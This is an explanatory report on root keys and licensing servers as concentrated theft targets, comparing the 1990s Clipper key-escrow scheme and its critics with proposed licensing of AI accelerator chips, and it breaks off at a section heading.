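# Root keys and licensing servers as concentrated targets in key escrow and AI chip licensing

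## Keys that decrypt, keys that authorize, and why they attract attackers

Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party keeps copies of other people's encryption keys, or parts of them, and releases them to authorized investigators. The US government proposed it for telephone calls in 1993, with a microchip called Clipper. Chip licensing, proposed about thirty years later, would apply to AI accelerators, the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A chip would work only while it had a current digital license from a regulator or another authority. The two schemes have different purposes, but in both, many devices depend on a few secrets. A key, database or server in that position is a concentrated target, because a single break-in affects every device or user that depends on it.

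### Keys, signatures and chains of trust

An encryption key is a number that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. In the simplest arrangement, sender and receiver share one secret key, which both scrambles and unscrambles messages. The length of the key determines how long an attacker would need to guess it. Clipper's keys were 80 bits long, according to *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, announced the standard behind the chip. Eighty bits allow $2^{80}$ keys, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, and a machine that tested a trillion of them a second would need some 38,000 years to try them all. Finding a stored copy of the key is usually far easier, so arguments about escrow concern storage and custody much more than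 the strength of the cipher.

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands the public key to anyone who wants it, and nobody can feasibly work out the first from the second. A digital signature is a number that the owner computes from a message *m* with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check it:

$$s = \text{Sign}(\text{private key}, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(\text{public key}, m, s) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

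If a single character of *m* changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not hide the message, which may be sent unencrypted.

Some home routers run only software signed by their maker, a design called secure boot. At the factory, the maker writes its public key into memory that nobody can later alter. It signs each update with the private key, which stays at headquarters, and publishes the file and the signature together. Each time the router starts, it uses the public key to check the signature before loading the software, and it will not run a file that an intruder has changed. AI chips already have secure boot. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, quotes Nvidia's description of its H100 processor, in which a security component authenticates the firmware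 (the chip's low-level software) before the processor may start.

The router accepts the maker's key directly, but many systems add a step or two using certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or company. In the common procedure for software, described by Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a signer generates a key pair and sends the public key to a certification authority, which confirms the signer's identity and returns a signed certificate.

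Suppose the router maker uses a root key to sign a certificate for its software department, which signs the updates. The router stores only the root's public key. It uses that key to check the certificate, then uses the department's public key, which is in the certificate, to check the update. This sequence is called a chain of trust, and the public key or certificate installed in the device, where the chain starts, is the trust anchor. The maker can leave the root's private key in a vault for years while the department signs files every week. But someone who stole the root's private key could issue certificates for their own keys, and every router would accept them.

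### What a thief can do with each kind of key

Barker and Barker (2025) warn in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a NIST draft, that someone who steals a decrypting key may be able to read everything encrypted under it, past and future. Past traffic is vulnerable because an eavesdropper can record it in encrypted form for years before obtaining the key. One industry organization raised this concern about Clipper in 1993, saying that anyone who learned a device's built-in key could decrypt everything the device had ever sent or would send. NIST replied that procedures for controlling that key were outside the scope of the standard, and that later designs could add technical controls.

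A thief who steals an authorizing key can impersonate its owner but can't use the key to read messages. In the router example, the thief can sign any program, and every router will accept it as the maker's own. Barker and Barker note that a thief with a certification authority's key can produce fraudulent certificates and fraudulent versions of the lists that withdraw certificates.

The two kinds of theft also differ in what the owner can repair. If a signing key is stolen, the owner can replace it, which stops most further harm once devices reject the old key. Earlier signatures still become doubtful. In Barker and Barker's example, someone receives a signed message on day 1 and a thief gets the key on day 15. The receiver, who has held the message all along, may still trust it, but an outsider has less reason to, since the receiver might have obtained the key and altered the message. If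 a decrypting key is stolen, replacing it protects only future traffic, and the thief can still read the recordings they already have.

The two kinds of key overlap somewhat. Someone with a shared secret key can encrypt false messages as well as read real ones, so some keys that decrypt also allow impersonation. A thief with a signing key can obtain secrets indirectly by signing software that copies them.

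The attacks described so far damage secrecy (who can read something) or authenticity (whether a message or program comes from its apparent source). An attacker can also damage availability (whether a system works when people need it) without stealing anything, by deleting a key or knocking out the server that uses it. Barker and Barker count deletion as a form of compromise. The harm depends on what the key was for. If the router maker lost its signing key, customers would miss updates, but their routers would keep running. If escrow agents lost their database, telephones would still work, but wiretaps would fail. If the licensing key or server were lost, chips that need periodic license renewals would stop working once their current licenses ran out.

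### Guarding keys and withdrawing trust in them

Valuable private keys are usually kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures internally and does not let the key out. ND-ISAC (2024), an information-sharing body for US defense contractors, describes a federal requirement on private key storage that is moving software producers toward such modules. The modules protect well against copying, but less well against an intruder who takes over a computer with permission to request signatures, because the module cannot distinguish the intruder's requests from legitimate ones. Cooper and colleagues list theft of a signing key and signing of malicious code as separate threats, and mention that a system may require two or more trusted people to approve each signature.

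Attestation runs the check in the opposite direction. The device uses a private key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity and software, and a remote party verifies the statement. Petrie wants chips to attest that they have installed the licensing firmware and can no longer go back to an older version without it. Nvidia already offers something similar in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data centers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software cryptographically confirms that components are genuine and their configuration intact on the company's two latest chip generations. Such statements are reliable only if the key inside the chip stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false reports in the chip's name.

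Revocation means telling devices to stop trusting a key or certificate. Revoking a key in the middle of a chain is fairly simple. The authority above it signs a notice, and devices that receive the notice reject the key from then on. A device that never receives it will go on accepting signatures made with the stolen key. Somebody also has to discover the theft, and Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst form.

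A root key is harder to withdraw because no higher key can vouch for its replacement. Everyone who relies on it has to obtain and install a new trust anchor, which, according to Barker and Barker, typically involves expensive physical procedures. They think this may justify elaborate precautions beforehand. More generally, they advise designing systems so that the loss of one key exposes as little as possible. Clipper partly followed that advice by giving every chip its own key, but it then gathered copies of those keys in escrow. Chip licensing has a similar problem, at least in its simplest form, where one regulator's signature works on every chip.

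### Clipper and chip licensing

Clipper was an attempt to give telephone users strong encryption without ending wiretaps. Each chip had its own secret unit key, and two escrow agents were each to hold one component of it, so that neither could rebuild the key alone. An investigator with legal authorization would collect both components, reconstruct the unit key and use it to recover the key for a particular call. All interoperable chips shared a second secret, the family key, which protected the field investigators used to identify the chip that had made the call. The standard took effect in March 1994, and its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies. NIST had received comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. Fewer people reached that view independently than these figures suggest, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties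 group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments.

A chip license is a signed digital message that lets a chip perform a stated amount of work, whereas an export license is a government permit to ship goods abroad. In Petrie's design, the chip checks the regulator's signature, counts down its allowance as it works, and halts at zero unless its owner has supplied another license. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip maker signs the firmware. The maker's firmware-signing key therefore ranks above the regulator's key in the chain of trust, and a thief could attack the scheme through either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents licensing as a possible future option for governments, if the risks of AI warrant it or when they deal with less trusted actors. *Toward a Global Regime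 for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes licensing as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large AI projects on chips already in use. It also names forged licenses as a key enforcement risk.

No known law or regulation in force in late 2026 requires AI chips to hold such a license in order to run. Governments and companies have been adopting or considering narrower measures, which deal with where chips are or who uses them and do not make a chip's operation depend on a signed license. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to supply location information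 for government audits; its software for this covers more than 100,000 processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that lawmakers had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense package, which Congress had yet to pass.

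### The positions and what divides them

Supporters of escrow thought the government could guard the keys well enough by using two escrow agents, following strict handling procedures and requiring legal authorization for every release. Critics doubted that any central store of decryption keys could be safe, and many did not want the government to hold one even if it were safe.

Supporters of chip licensing point first to enforcement. Petrie argues that stolen or smuggled chips would soon stop working without new licenses, and that regulators could withhold licenses if an AI system turned out to be dangerous. Opponents object to building any means of disabling chips into the hardware. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, argues that even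 the bill's security mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses. It also notes that the version it examined would have had officials assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch.

A middle position is to verify where chips are but reject any power to turn them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the bill on these grounds in *The Chip Security Act* and states that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause the group quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, so a manufacturer could presumably still build one voluntarily.

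Part of this disagreement is about how much power governments should have over private communication and computing, which evidence about keys can't settle. The rest is easier to resolve. One issue is what a thief would gain, since a stolen escrow database and a stolen license key do different kinds of harm, and a stolen firmware key may be worse than either. Another is the record of past losses, which includes the stolen signing keys used in the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, and the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It also matters how often a key is used. A root key can be kept in a vault, while a key that signs licenses for a large fleet of chips must be used regularly, and it is unclear whether anyone can protect the second nearly as well as the first. Designers can also split a key among several holders, give different batches of chips different keys, and plan for replacing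 keys. Much of the case for either scheme depends on how far those measures would limit the damage from a theft.

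## The case that escrowed keys can be guarded: Clipper's two agents

The government's argument for Clipper started from the public's need for strong encryption. Businesses and private citizens would use it to protect their calls, but criminals would use it too, and police who tapped their telephones would hear only noise. On February 4, 1994, the White House (1994) announced that a review had confirmed both the need for sound encryption and the importance of keeping authorized wiretaps readable, and that key escrow met both aims. At a workshop that June, William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had developed the system, said the choice was between flawed cryptography, strong cryptography that no outsider could read, and escrow. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) records his view that escrow was the most likely to balance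 privacy, public safety, national security and companies' ability to sell new products.

Clipper's encryption was strong for its time. Its cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, while the Data Encryption Standard, the government's existing cipher for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys. The extra 24 bits multiply the number of possible keys by about 17 million.

Officials also promised that nobody could decrypt a conversation alone. In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), issued the same day as the White House statement, Janet Reno named NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division to hold the two components of each unit key. She said that one component was useless without the other, and that the rules on who could be wiretapped would not change. NIST expected the system to cost about $14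 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) is the fullest public account of how the agencies guarded the keys. Neither author was neutral. Smid managed the escrow program at NIST, and Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist, had reviewed the classified design as an outside expert and favored its adoption. They describe safeguards meant to make the risk of unauthorized access negligible, but say they do not assess how well those safeguards work. The article is therefore good evidence of the procedures but much weaker evidence that they would have stopped a determined thief.

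### The access field

Before a call, two Clipper telephones agreed on a session key, an 80-bit number that encrypted that call and no other. The unit key never encrypted speech, only the session key. At the start of the call each chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

$$\text{LEAF} = E_{KF}\big(\,E_{KU}(KS)\;\|\;UID\;\|\;EA\,\big)$$

Here *KS* is the session key, which takes up 80 bits once the chip has encrypted it under its unit key *KU*. *UID* is the chip's 32-bit serial number and *EA* is a 16-bit checksum. The chip joined the encrypted session key, serial number and checksum end to end and encrypted the result under the family key *KF*. An investigator with the family key could remove the outer layer and read the serial number, but needed the unit key to recover the session key. Both telephones used the same session key, so the unit key of either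 one was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation once the outer layer was removed.

The checksum was meant to stop users from sending a false access field that investigators couldn't use. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that someone with a prototype card could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 42 minutes. Denning and Smid answered that this was too slow for telephone calls and that production cards could lock up after too many failures. Blaze's method let a user evade a wiretap but didn't let an eavesdropper listen to anyone else's calls.

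All interoperable chips shared three secrets: the family key, the Skipjack algorithm and the method for building the access field. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, NIST (1994) said that someone who stole the family key, and worked out how to use it, would learn only the serial numbers of the devices on a call. The family key alone does not seem to expose the content of calls, but serial numbers would let an eavesdropper follow one device from line to line. A leak of all three secrets would have been worse for the government because, according to Denning and Smid, someone who knew them could build devices that worked with Clipper telephones but left out escrow. The chips were therefore designed to resist reverse engineering, and NIST estimated that specialized laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the protection. The NSA published Skipjack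 in June 1998, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

### One key from two components

The obvious way to split an 80-bit key is to give each agent 40 bits, but that would have been a poor design. A dishonest official would have had to guess only the other 40 bits, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second could do that in about one second. Clipper's components were each 80 bits long, and the unit key was their exclusive-or, written ⊕. This operation compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With four bits instead of 80:

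$$\underbrace{0110}_{\text{component 1}} \oplus \underbrace{1101}_{\text{component 2}} = \underbrace{1011}_{\text{unit key}}$$

Suppose an official has only component 1. If component 2 is 0000, the key is 0110. If it is 0001, the key is 0111. Each of the 16 possible values of component 2 gives a different key, and component 1 doesn't make any of them more likely. With 80 bits, the official must still consider all $2^{80}$ possible keys, as many as someone who has seen neither component. This holds only if the components are random and stay apart, and keeping them apart was harder than Reno's announcement suggested.

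### Programming the chips

Clipper chips left the factory blank, and their unit keys were created later, in a programming session. Before the session, officers from each escrow agent used a smart card and a personal computer to generate two random numbers, a seed and a "key number." They saved the numbers on disks, sealed these in numbered packages that would show tampering, and carried them to a secure facility for classified work. Two other agencies, the Department of Justice and the FBI, had each generated one component of the family key. Denning and Smid report that one copy of each component went to the facility by overnight mail and an officer brought another.

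At least one officer from each escrow agent had to stay in the room throughout. If either stepped out, everyone left, and both officers had to be there to reopen the door. They loaded their disks into a single workstation and typed arbitrary characters. The workstation used the seeds and the typing to generate a stream of paired values. One value in each pair became a chip's unit key, and the other became component 1. The workstation computed component 2 as the exclusive-or of the two. Other equipment wrote the unit key, the serial number and the family key into the chips, at about 120 chips an hour.

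The workstation made each complete key first and split it afterwards. During a session, one computer held the family key, both components and the unit key for every chip in the batch. A hidden program on that machine could have copied everything, which would have made separating the components later useless. Anyone who obtained both seeds and a record of the keystrokes could presumably have regenerated the whole batch. As precautions, the staff wiped the hard disk and installed fresh commercial software before first using the machine, ran a program to erase key data after each session, and locked the hard disks in a safe that took two people to open.

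This procedure was hard to reconcile with the published standard. After a member of the public asked for the components to be independent, NIST added a requirement that each be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent." But in the sessions that Denning and Smid describe, each agent supplied a seed and a shared machine generated both components. Someone else objected that the chip itself did not enforce control by two parties. NIST agreed that this was not an original design criterion, said that administrative controls were sufficient for now, and suggested that later chips could enforce two-party control.

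The Justice Department and the FBI each kept copies of their own component of the family key. According to Denning and Smid, representatives of both brought the components on separate disks to set up each machine that decrypted calls. At the programming facility, however, the components were kept together. Denning and Smid say both sets of disks were in one locked box inside a safe, while NIST told the senators that the safe held the combined key. On either account, a thief who got into the safe could have taken the whole family key.

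### Storage and release

The workstation encrypted the components under a key formed from both agents' key numbers, so neither agent could decrypt even its own component without the other's number. It then wrote four copies of each component to floppy disks. Two officers from each agent took that agent's disks back, and the agent stored two copies at its main site and two at a backup site, in safes that needed two people to open. The spare copies protected against fire or sabotage, but they also gave a thief more than one place to steal each component. The safes also held the key numbers, so someone who emptied one of each agent's safes would have needed only a way to run the secret Skipjack cipher to rebuild the unit keys.

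An investigator first needed an authorized wiretap. If the line carried encrypted speech, the agency ran it through a decryption device, a personal computer with a special circuit board, which held the family key and displayed the chip's serial number. The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) then required the agency to send a certification to each escrow agent. The certification had to name the agency and the official responsible, state that legal authority existed, give that authority's source and end date, and list the serial numbers of the chip and the decryption device. The procedures had separate versions for criminal wiretaps, foreign intelligence surveillance and state cases.

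Both agents "shall release" their components on receiving the certification. The procedures did not require the agency to send them the court order. In federal cases the investigating agency could certify its own request, and a government attorney then confirmed it in writing as soon as practicable, so the agents could release the components before the confirmation arrived. State and local police had to apply through their principal prosecuting attorney. A component stolen from one agent was useless without the other's, but both agents acted on the same certification, so a false one that got past the first agent would probably have got past the second.

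Two officers from each agent then carried the disks to the listening post. They checked that the decryption device was the one named in the certification, loaded the disks, and typed in the date when the surveillance had to end. The device combined the key numbers, decrypted the components, and computed the unit key from them. Both components and the complete key were now in one machine for the first time since programming. The officers destroyed the disks that held the components and took the key numbers back with them.

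The unit key stayed in the device for the rest of the wiretap. Investigators could use it to decrypt new calls almost as they happened, as well as calls they had recorded while waiting for the key. When the surveillance ended, an officer gave the command to delete the key, and each escrow agent received an authenticated confirmation. If an agent received no confirmation within a set period after the court order expired, it had to alert the Justice Department.

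Deletion mattered because nobody could change a chip's unit key. NIST explained that if users could change it, they could defeat the access field. If a telephone's key was compromised, the owner would have to learn of it and then replace the hardware. The senators had asked whether someone acquiring a chip could check that its keys were still safe, and NIST's answer did not mention a way to check.

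### What was working in 1994

Denning and Smid distinguish between an interim system, in place from May 1994, and a final one that the agencies were still building.

| Safeguard | Interim system, mid-1994 | Planned final system |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of components | Encrypted floppy disks in double-locked safes | Workstations with access controls and a trusted operating system |
| Delivery for a wiretap | Officers from both agents carry sealed disks | Encrypted electronic transmission |
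| Deletion of the unit key | An officer gives a command | Automatic when the authorization ends |
| Audit records | Mostly manual logs, locked in safes | Automatic logging |
| Decryption device | One prototype | A device designed for users who may lack security clearance |

Officials promised some of the later features early on. *Key Escrow Procedures* (1993), a mailing-list account of a government briefing that September, describes key components that would travel over an encrypted channel, work in only one decryption device, and stop working when the authorization ended. In the interim system, officers carried the disks themselves, compared the device's serial number by eye, and relied on the police to give the delete command.

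Some parts of the system had also been used much more than others. By March 1994 the agents had escrowed keys for 17,000 chips, according to Oldehoeft, so the staff had practice with programming sessions and sealed storage. But by then they had never released a key for an actual wiretap. Before the first release, the software had to come under formal change control, and the Justice Department had to give the system interim accreditation. The equipment and written instructions for release, decryption and deletion existed, but nobody had yet tested them with a busy police force or against a dishonest insider. There was little time left to do so, since Clipper was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum.

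The planned changes would have removed some weaknesses and added others. Automatic deletion is better than relying on an officer to remember. But the designers also wanted investigators to be able to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid certification, so they planned to move the key components from safes to workstations that could transmit them. Stealing the disks from the safes would require entering two buildings, while the workstations might be attacked remotely. Their security would depend on encryption and access controls that the agencies had yet to finish.

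### Objections to the procedures, and NIST's replies

When the government proposed the standard in July 1993, it had not said who the escrow agents would be or how they would operate. Seven federal organizations, 19 industry organizations and 213 individuals complained about the missing details. A member of NIST's computer security advisory board called the notice "content-free." NIST replied that choosing the agents was the Attorney General's responsibility, that security procedures for the components were outside the scope of the standard, and that the law did not require public comment on either. Reno named the agents on the date of NIST's reply, so commenters had no chance to respond to her final choice.

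NIST was right that a cipher's strength does not depend on who stores the keys, but its reply also acknowledged that protecting the encrypted information required strict security for the key components. Someone deciding whether to buy a Clipper telephone needed to know about both the cipher's strength and the security of the key components, and the formal process covered only one of them.

Others objected that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent for itself. Commerce and Treasury were both in the executive branch, under the same president. The Justice Department sponsored the system, wrote the release rules and checked compliance, and the FBI was the first intended user. Splitting the keys could stop a corrupt official at NIST or Treasury, but it offered less protection if the administration as a whole wanted access. NIST called this a policy question, separate from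 the technical standard, and relied on the Constitution, existing law and the Attorney General's review to prevent abuse.

People whose calls the government decrypted could do little to enforce the rules themselves. The Department of Justice stated that its procedures gave them no rights, and that a breach would not be grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a trial. *Key Escrow Procedures* had already called this clause the most ominous in the draft. The department committed to checking in federal cases that authorizations existed and that agencies' ability to decrypt had ended on time, but said only that it "may" inquire in state cases.

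John Gilmore, a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked the escrow agents for their key databases under the Freedom of Information Act. EFF notes that releasing them would in effect have let anyone decrypt Clipper calls. NIST told the senators that it could lawfully withhold the key components because the act exempts information whose disclosure could help people evade a statute or regulation.

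The administration made some concessions on independence. By June 1994 the Vice President had asked for a review of other possible escrow agents, and an interagency group was looking at organizations outside the Cabinet departments. It had not yet recommended any changes.

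## The case against any central store of decryption keys

Government policy on who should hold the keys changed within weeks. On July 20, 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, offering to work with industry on a new escrow system in which private companies could serve as escrow agents. The system would be voluntary and exportable, could run in software, and would not depend on a secret cipher. About a year of near silence followed, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies.

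In August 1995 the administration offered software companies an incentive to adopt key escrow. Export rules favored products with keys of no more than 40 bits, and NIST's *Export Criteria Discussion Draft* (1995) proposed to allow 64 bits if approved agents held the keys. Under a later draft, such software could not encrypt anything until the user's keys were in escrow. Officials feared that someone would find an easy way to remove the escrow feature, so they kept the 64-bit limit to have some chance of breaking the cipher.

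### What the draft criteria required of agents

The US government, or a foreign government under an agreement with Washington, would certify the escrow agents. NIST's *Key Escrow Agent Criteria* (1995), a draft for a meeting with industry that December, listed 20 requirements.

The first six dealt mainly with security. An agent had to make sure that the failure of a single person, procedure or mechanism could not expose a key, for instance by splitting keys or requiring two people to handle them. It had to protect keys with encryption or safes, check that requests were authentic, and keep secret whose keys the police had asked for. It also had to keep at least two copies of every key in separate places, which guarded against fire but gave thieves another target, as Clipper's backup safes did.

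The other 14 requirements covered investigators' access and the agent's business standing. An agent needed at least one employee with a SECRET clearance, a log of every request and release, and the ability to respond faster in an emergency. It had to keep keys for as long as an investigation might need them, carry liability insurance, and promise to transfer its equipment and data to another approved agent if it closed. Agents for products sold in the United States had to be American, with no more than a quarter of their stock foreign-owned.

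Some of these requirements were weak. The draft set no minimum for the insurance, and an agent could certify that it had a security policy without showing the policy to anyone. Agents would have to renew their certification periodically, but the draft did not require an outside test of their defenses. NIST accepted that criminal penalties alone would not prevent abuse, and it expected that some agents could tell from their records whose keys they held. It had not yet decided whether users could ever be the only holders of their own keys, because it wanted agents to be independent of the people under surveillance.

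By the end of 1996, the Commerce Department envisioned in its regulations a worldwide system of such agents, who would answer government requests within two hours, day or night. People increasingly called these arrangements "key recovery," a broader term for any scheme that lets a third party obtain decryption keys without the user's help.

### A second way to read a message

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) was the best-known technical reply. Its eleven authors included John Gilmore; Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper's access field; and Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. They started from what governments wanted, which was fast access to both communications and stored files, almost everywhere, without the user's knowledge. They argued that any system providing this needs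 a highly sensitive key, or a collection of keys, that someone must keep both secret and readily available for years.

Without key recovery, an eavesdropper on a well-designed system can reach the message only through the sender, the recipient or the cipher itself. Key recovery adds a route through the agent, which the user cannot inspect or close and isn't supposed to notice anyone using. Abelson and colleagues contrast this with a company that keeps spare keys for its own files, where the manager usually knows the person asking for a key and the owner of the files can complain if someone takes one improperly. When access is secret, the user has the strongest reason to watch for abuse but cannot do so.

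Whether key escrow makes users less safe depends on what they would otherwise have used. In 1996 most telephone calls and computer files had no encryption, and the National Research Council concluded that escrowed encryption would protect them better than none. It would protect them less well than the same encryption without escrow. Supporters tended to compare escrowed encryption with no encryption, while critics compared it with encryption without escrow. The critics' comparison became more relevant as strong encryption without escrow got cheaper and easier to use.

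### Why a thief would choose the agent

The simplest key-recovery system is a database of users' keys. Another design avoids the database by attaching an extra copy of each message's session key to the message itself:

$$E_{KS}(\text{message}) \;\|\; E_{\text{recipient}}(KS) \;\|\; E_{\text{agent}}(KS)$$

The sender encrypts the message under the session key *KS*, then encrypts *KS* once with the recipient's public key and once with the agent's. The recipient uses the first copy. If the police produce a valid request, the agent decrypts the second with its private key. The agent doesn't have to store anything about individual users, but a thief who copied that one private key could read every message sent through the system. The agent also needs the key for each recovery, so it can't simply lock the key in a vault.

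Abelson and colleagues called using one key for all of an agent's users one of the worst designs for withstanding failure, and noted that several commercial systems worked almost exactly this way. An agent could use a different key for each user, but it would then have to distribute and manage millions of keys. In either design, each message has to identify its agent so that investigators know where to go, and thieves can use the same information to choose a target.

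Dishonest employees could misuse the keys for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. Whole institutions could misuse them too. A national police force, for example, might use its access to help its own country's companies. An honest key holder could still be fooled by an impostor, since it would receive urgent requests from officers it had never met. Digital signatures would help, but a thief who stole an officer's signing key could forge requests for many other people's keys.

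### Forward secrecy

Key recovery also interferes with a safeguard for past messages. Two telephones can agree on a session key without either one sending it. In the usual method, which Diffie helped invent, both start with the same public numbers, such as 5 and 23. One telephone picks a secret random number, 6, divides $5^6$ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other picks 15, does the same with $5^{15}$ and sends 19. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power and again keeps the remainder:

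$$19^{6} \bmod 23 \;=\; 8^{15} \bmod 23 \;=\; 2$$

Both arrive at 2, the session key. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so an eavesdropper who sees the values exchanged, here 8 and 19, can't work back to the secrets. When the call ends, both telephones delete 6, 15 and 2. Someone who recorded the call and seized both telephones the next day would find nothing that could decrypt it. Cryptographers use the term forward secrecy when keys stolen later can't decrypt earlier conversations.

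Key recovery requires someone to keep a means of decrypting a call after it ends. A Clipper chip's unit key, for example, could decrypt any recording of the chip's earlier calls. Escrow agents could limit this risk by destroying keys after a few weeks, but the 1995 criteria required them to keep keys for as long as investigators might need them.

This objection became more important as companies adopted forward secrecy. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) responded to new calls for government access from the FBI and the British prime minister. Most of its fifteen authors had worked on the 1997 report. They wrote that every known method of third-party escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy, and that a system that let police read the past year's messages would let a thief read them too. Without escrow, an attacker who broke into a system with forward secrecy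 could read only what passed through it between the break-in and its discovery.

They also raised a problem with authenticated encryption, a newer technique that uses one temporary key both to hide a message and to show that nobody has altered it. An agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them. They expected that going back to separate keys for the two jobs would double the computation and introduce new mistakes.

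### Running it for everyone

In 1997 there were already more than 800 encryption products worldwide, and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States might ask for keys. Abelson and colleagues estimated what a worldwide system could involve by 2000:

| Part of the system | Estimate for 2000 |
|---|---|
| Encryption products | Thousands |
| Key-recovery agents | Thousands |
| Law enforcement agencies | Tens of thousands |
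| Users | Millions, out of about 100 million people on the Internet |
| Public-private key pairs | Tens of millions or more |
| Recoverable session keys | Hundreds of billions |

These rough projections assumed that governments would get the near-universal adoption they wanted. A voluntary system that few people joined would have been much smaller, but much less useful to the police. Clipper's agents had run only a small interim system, so there was little experience to build on.

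For each request, a key-recovery agent would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the permitted dates. It would then have to recover the right key, put it in a usable format, send it securely and record what it had done. The 1996 regulations allowed two hours for all of this. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" argued that few secure systems could do it even in a full day, and that agents in a hurry would sometimes approve false requests or release the wrong key. It also pointed out that researchers had found weaknesses in most key-recovery proposals after their release, including Clipper, which came from one of the world's most capable cryptographic agencies.

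Key escrow across borders also raises questions that better engineering can't settle. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues asked whether French and German organizations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data, and whether messages between the United States and China would need keys escrowed with both governments. They regarded jurisdiction as perhaps the greatest obstacle.

### Vulnerability and liability

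The National Research Council was more cautious than the 1997 paper. It agreed that gathering keys with a few agents would create a "big, fat target," and that if one agent held complete keys, a single compromise would expose them all. A company that gave its keys to an outside agent would have two places to defend, since a thief could rob or blackmail either one. If agents connected their systems to networks, outsiders might steal every key remotely, and the council wanted a plan for recovering from such a loss.

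It also said that a well-funded agent might guard a key better than its owner did, in which case escrow would add only a negligible risk. It noted that procedural risks tend to become real problems over time, but that only operating experience would show how serious the risks in the agents' procedures were. By early 1996 Clipper's interim system still lacked the promised automatic deletion of keys after a wiretap, which was a discouraging early sign.

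Liability was another difficulty. Government agents, unlike private ones, could avoid paying for an improper disclosure by using sovereign immunity, which limits lawsuits against the state. If a thief used a stolen key to read the details of large financial deals, the losses could be enormous, and the National Research Council doubted that making agents pay the full amount would be good policy. It suggested that Congress might set a limit, as it had for nuclear power plants, where the operator and the government together covered up to $560 million per accident. A limit would make it easier for companies to enter the business, but it could leave victims only partly compensated and would weaken an agent's incentive to spend on security.

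Liability might also depend on whether users had a choice. Someone who picked escrowed encryption when a stronger alternative was legal might have to bear the loss. The council thought the escrow agent should bear more of it if the government allowed only escrowed encryption.

### How far the argument extends

The objection about forward secrecy applies only to decryption keys, because it concerns recorded messages that a thief can read later. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argues that the only direct damage from the theft of a certification authority's private key would be forged certificates, while the theft of a recovery agent's secrets might expose all of its users. It also argues against keeping spare copies of signing keys, because an owner who loses one can revoke it and get another.

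Much of the rest of the case depends on scale and speed. Companies already keep spare keys for their employees' encrypted laptops, and in 2015 Abelson and colleagues accepted that this works tolerably well within a business or a well-regulated industry in one country. Their case is therefore strongest against a system that must serve thousands of agencies quickly, secretly and across borders, and weaker against a small store that is accountable to its own users. An authority that dealt with a few hundred known customers and could take a week to handle each request would avoid many of the operational problems, whatever its keys were used for.

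Other parts of the case apply to any key that many people or devices depend on. Insiders can misuse it, impostors can deceive its holders, and thieves will spend more to get it as its value grows. Frequent use also gives attackers more opportunities. A chip licensing scheme would face these risks too, even though its keys sign licenses rather than decrypt messages.

The 1997 report says these problems would exist regardless of a system's design. That seems right, but their size seems to depend on the design, since the report also explains that some designs would expose one session and others every user. The report gives no failure rates or way to estimate them, so its argument shows that key recovery adds risk without showing how much.

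### Distributed stores and certified agents

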